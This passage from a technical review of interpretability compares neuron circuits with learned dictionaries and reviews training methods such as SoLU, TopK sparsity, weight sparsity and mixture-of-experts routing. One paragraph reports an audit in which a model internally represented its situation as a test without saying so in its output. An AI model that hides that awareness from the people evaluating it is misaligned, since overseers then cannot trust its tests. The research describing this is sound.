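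Results on ordinary text are mixed. Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or strongly dominant role, though the team accepts that some are truly polysemantic. With the same limit on the loss, inneratom-ai found that the share of neurons needed for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number grows about 20-fold, to far too many to read one by one.

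The result also depends on which autoencoders were tested. Arora and colleagues used published ones trained on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. None were trained on MLP activations, as the autoencoder of Bricken and colleagues was, and the agreement test did not include cross-layer transcoders. The result therefore shows only that neurons match one family of dictionaries, not that they match the best possible dictionary. But the comparison favoured the autoencoders in one respect, because their circuits could include an error term, a single unit that carries everything the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

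Cammarata, who worked with Tigges at the company Goodfire, disputes the original case for learned features. He attributes the median score of 0 in the 2023 study largely to weak tools and an early model. He attributes much of the remaining mixing to neurons that gradually extended their role. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A rater who saw only the finished neuron could easily call it polysemantic. The explanation is plausible for neurons like this, but a label for such a neuron still has to cover everything it detects.

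### Faults of learned dictionaries

Neurons reproduce a layer's activations exactly, while a dictionary of learned features only approximates them. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model lost 21% of the benefit it gets from the MLP. With a dictionary of 131,072 features, it lost only 5.5%.

Such percentages can make the error look smaller than it is. If deleting a layer raises the loss by 5 and the reconstruction raises it by 0.25, the dictionary "recovers" 95%, but a rise of 0.25 can undo much of a model's training. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into the residual stream made a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit means inserting autoencoders at many layers. In reply,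 Leo Gao, who had worked on autoencoders at OpenAI, largely agreed, while Neel Nanda cautioned that converting loss into computing power is difficult.

Features also split as a dictionary grows. The dictionary with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 had three, one mainly for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that encode readable text. The next size up had many more. Bricken and colleagues see this as a useful choice between coarse and fine descriptions. The number of units in the circuit behind a behaviour therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

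Splitting can also leave gaps in what a feature covers. The Arabic feature did not fire on the prefix "al-", but another Arabic feature did. A researcher who switched off only the main feature would wrongly conclude that the model can handle some Arabic without it.

### Which to use

Neurons are the better starting point for most traces. They need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, and a researcher can compare them across versions of a model. The researcher should record MLP activations, rank neurons with RelP or a similar method, and check faithfulness and completeness on new examples. Learned features are worth adding when the neurons' roles remain unclear or when many neurons jointly represent a feature that none of them represents alone, as with Arabic script. Any comparison of the two kinds of circuit should include the dictionary's error terms.

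Detecting a known kind of text may not require a circuit. Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced much of the work on learned features, has shifted its focus from breaking models down completely into interpretable components to safety work that can produce benefits within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors have to inspect internal activity directly. The shift doesn't favour neurons over learned features, because a neuron circuit is also a breakdown into components.

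Translating a model's activity into words avoids choosing between neurons and features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe a residual stream vector in text and another to rebuild the vector from that text. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, and a description doesn't identify which neurons to switch off to test whether it is correct.

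## Train a language model so that its neurons come out cleaner

Neurons, learned features and written descriptions can be used to interpret a model after training. A developer who controls the training can also change the model so that more features end up on single neurons. Any such change has to improve on ordinary models, in which Arora and colleagues already found neuron circuits about as small as circuits of learned features.

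### The softmax linear unit

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in the MLP. The usual choice, GELU, multiplies each pre-activation by a fraction between 0 and 1 that depends on that pre-activation alone. In the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, the fraction depends on the whole layer:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

The fractions add up to 1, so strong neurons leave little for weak ones. Suppose four neurons have pre-activations (4, 1, 4, 1). Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7, 54.6 and 2.7, which gives fractions of 0.476 for the strong neurons and 0.024 for the weak ones. Multiplying each pre-activation by its fraction gives the output (1.91, 0.024, 1.91, 0.024). The strong neurons' values were 4 times as large as the weak ones' and are now about 80 times as large.

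SoLU also weakens features that are spread over several neurons. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU turns the first into about (3.79, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. A feature therefore keeps 95% of its strength on one neuron but only 25% when spread over four, which favors representing features on single neurons during training.

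On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm directly after SoLU recovered the lost performance. With it, models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

Members of the team then judged 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes, without knowing which were which. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons were interpretable with SoLU, compared with about 35% without it. The difference was smaller at 64 layers, 42% compared with 33%, and the team doesn't know why. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary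 and SoLU models, so some of the gain may come from the normalisation.

### Features that pass through at small scale

LayerNorm rescales every vector to a standard size, so it can undo the weakening. SoLU turns the pre-activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) into (3.79, 0, 0, 0) and (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), with lengths of 3.79 and 0.52. LayerNorm, without its learned gain and bias, turns these into (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) and (1, 1, −1, −1), which both have length 2. The feature spread across two neurons is small in the SoLU output but reaches the next weight matrix at full strength.

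The sum in SoLU's denominator cancels for the same reason:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x)).

Dividing by the sum changes the activations that a researcher reads but leaves the model's output the same.

To look for hidden features, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded. The performance results also suggest hidden features, because the models did worse when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered once LayerNorm could restore them. Elhage and colleagues took this as circumstantial evidence for superposition.

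Their interpretability test could not detect the problem because the evaluators saw only strong activations, recorded before the LayerNorm. In a later note, the team said they had become more pessimistic about this measure, at least for designs that favour clean strong activations. SoLU adds little overhead and makes strong activations cleaner, but some of the mixing seems to move into weak ones, where it is harder to find.

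### Switching off all but a few neurons

A stricter method sets weak activations to exactly zero, so no later normalisation can restore them. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons and, after a ReLU, keeps only the eight largest activations for each token.

GPT-4o-mini described 100 neurons per model, each from the examples that activated it most strongly. It then used each description to sort 20 new passages, half of which activated the neuron. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

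| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same prediction loss | 1,024 | None | 60.5% |
| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | None | 66.7% |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 86.6% |

Most of the improvement therefore comes from the limit rather than the width. The team sampled activating passages in proportion to activation strength, so the score is less informative about weak activations. Circuits were also small. For 14 of 15 additional prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the probability of the correct next token, and the median was 12.

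Limiting the number of active neurons requires a wider layer, with eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model that predicts equally well. Across 35 models, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant. At the largest width and strictest limit, 23% of neurons were dead. *TopK Language Models* (2025) also reports that a moderately larger model performs well when only selected layers have such a limit.

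Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to copy one of the sparse layers. About 150 sparse neurons made up 80% of each ordinary neuron's total association with the sparse layer. One ordinary neuron combined a sparse neuron that predicts body parts after "own" with another that predicts expressions of time after "upon". Compressing a wide layer of clean neurons into a narrow one can produce the kind of mixing researchers see in ordinary language models.

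The sparse model can also be used to test learned dictionaries, because its neurons are known. A sparse autoencoder trained on the MLP output, and given the correct number of directions and the correct number active, recovered the neurons' output vectors with an average cosine similarity of only 0.47. A transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.71. But the model is tiny, and most of its neurons track simple things such as loud noises or the moral of a story.

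### Removing most of the weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections between neurons in transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights they kept fell gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

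When training limits the number of nonzero weights, each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a feature widely uses up scarce weights. The limit also gives the residual stream preferred axes, because a rotation would fill in most of the zeros in its weight matrices.

To measure circuit size, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at or below a target with every other node fixed at its average activation. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a block reads or writes one residual coordinate. They counted the circuit's edges, the nonzero weights between its nodes. Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in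 an ordinary model with the same training loss.

The circuit for closing strings has nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type. Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause errors. It did, and long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

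Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. In *The Difference Between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity*, Gao calls this a "terrible cost" and says that having to train a special model is a downside of the method.

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits smaller and predictions better. But the team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in the smaller models, some nodes had several meanings, and on harder tasks the models spread concepts across nodes that also had other functions.

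To study ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark changed which mark the dense model predicted. A second example worked less well, and they call these results preliminary.

### Later tests of weight-sparse models

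Counting edges makes a weight-sparse model look simpler even if its computation isn't, because it has fewer weights everywhere. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) found this after removing 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier. The circuits had about 3 or 9 times fewer weights than before but slightly more nodes, and single neurons were no better at telling classes apart. Zhang removed the weights after training and kept far more of them than Gao and colleagues did, so the result doesn't refute theirs. But it does show that removing weights from a trained model doesn't reliably make its neurons cleaner.

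Drori (2026), in *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues on simple stories and counted nodes instead of edges. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, so the difference is not just a result of counting weights. But several checks suggested that the circuits did not reflect what the full model was doing:

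- The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10.
- Some nodes changed roles. One responded to women's names in the circuit and to men's names in the full model.
- Drori searched for circuits using sentences about a man and a woman. Many of the circuits then chose the wrong pronoun when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time.

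Normalisation is again part of the problem, because removing nodes makes the residual stream smaller and the final normalisation then amplifies whatever signal remains. A few nodes can therefore produce a confident answer. When Drori fixed the scaling at its value in the full model, circuits became much larger. He set removed nodes to zero, and acknowledges that holding them at their averages might have given more faithful circuits. The criticism applies to the search for circuits and does not show whether sparse training makes neurons cleaner.

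In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested one weight at a time rather than circuits. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. On new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25%.

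Short rules describing single weights passed reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues and for 9.6% in a sparse story model. They passed for only 1.5% in an ordinary version of the story model and 0.4% in the smallest Pythia model. Sparse training therefore makes single weights easier to describe, but most of the remaining weights have no short rule that passes reliably.

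### Routing tokens to experts

Many large models already use only some of their neurons on each token to save compute. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one MLP with many separate MLPs, called experts. A small router selects a few experts for each token, and all neurons in the others are off. If each expert handles only part of the text, its neurons may have fewer features to represent.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested this in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*. They took the small compression model used to study superposition and divided it into experts. With the total number of parameters fixed, models with more experts stored fewer features per dimension. The undivided model reconstructed its inputs more accurately, though its advantage shrank as the number of experts grew. So the experts were cleaner partly because they stored less. The paper also uses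 "monosemantic" to mean less superposition, and a model can have less superposition without its features lying on individual neurons.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked at neurons in 12 language models. They trained probes for 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and programming languages. In mixture-of-experts models, probes that used a single expert neuron often did almost as well as probes that used many, while single-neuron probes on ordinary MLPs did clearly worse. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, also did better than an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

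Two choices by Herbst and colleagues make the experts look better. They reported the best expert for each concept, so a layer with 64 experts had 64 chances where an ordinary layer had one. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router sent to it. If a neuron responds to both French and chemistry but its expert never receives chemistry, the neuron appears to respond only to French. This result is useful for interpreting that expert, but part of the separation comes from the router.

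The mixing may then reappear in the choice of expert. For each expert, *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) took the 20 learned features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and assigned each feature by meaning to one of about 50 clusters. The features of an expert with one subject would all fall in one cluster, while 20 random features would fall in about 16.6. Experts averaged 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in OLMoE.

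Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons. Unrelated features rarely occur together, so they interfere less when they share an expert. Training also usually rewards the router for using all experts equally, which can split a single subject among several of them.

Herbst and colleagues came to a more favourable conclusion about whole experts. They had a language model describe hundreds of experts, and most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1 at distinguishing text where the expert was active from text where it wasn't. But they based each description on the 20 passages where the expert contributed most, while Lasy and colleagues studied when the router selects an expert. Both results could be true, since an expert could have one main function and still receive many kinds of text.

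Making experts smaller does not guarantee that each one specializes. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), each expert can write only one direction to the residual stream, much like a single neuron. 15% of these experts specialized in one category, such as time or finance, judging by the next tokens they promote.

### Gated neurons

Gating could also make activity sparser. In a SwiGLU neuron, a strongly negative first sum nearly closes the gate, since SiLU turns −5 into −0.03. But the gate never closes completely, so a second sum of 30 would still give an activation of about −1.

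The comparison between experts and ordinary MLPs doesn't isolate the effect of gating, because Herbst and colleagues use the same gated formula for both. Tigges and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B barely needs its weaker activations, but that model has both gates and experts. To isolate the effect, a researcher would have to train two models that differ only in whether they have gates, and score their neurons over the full range of activations.
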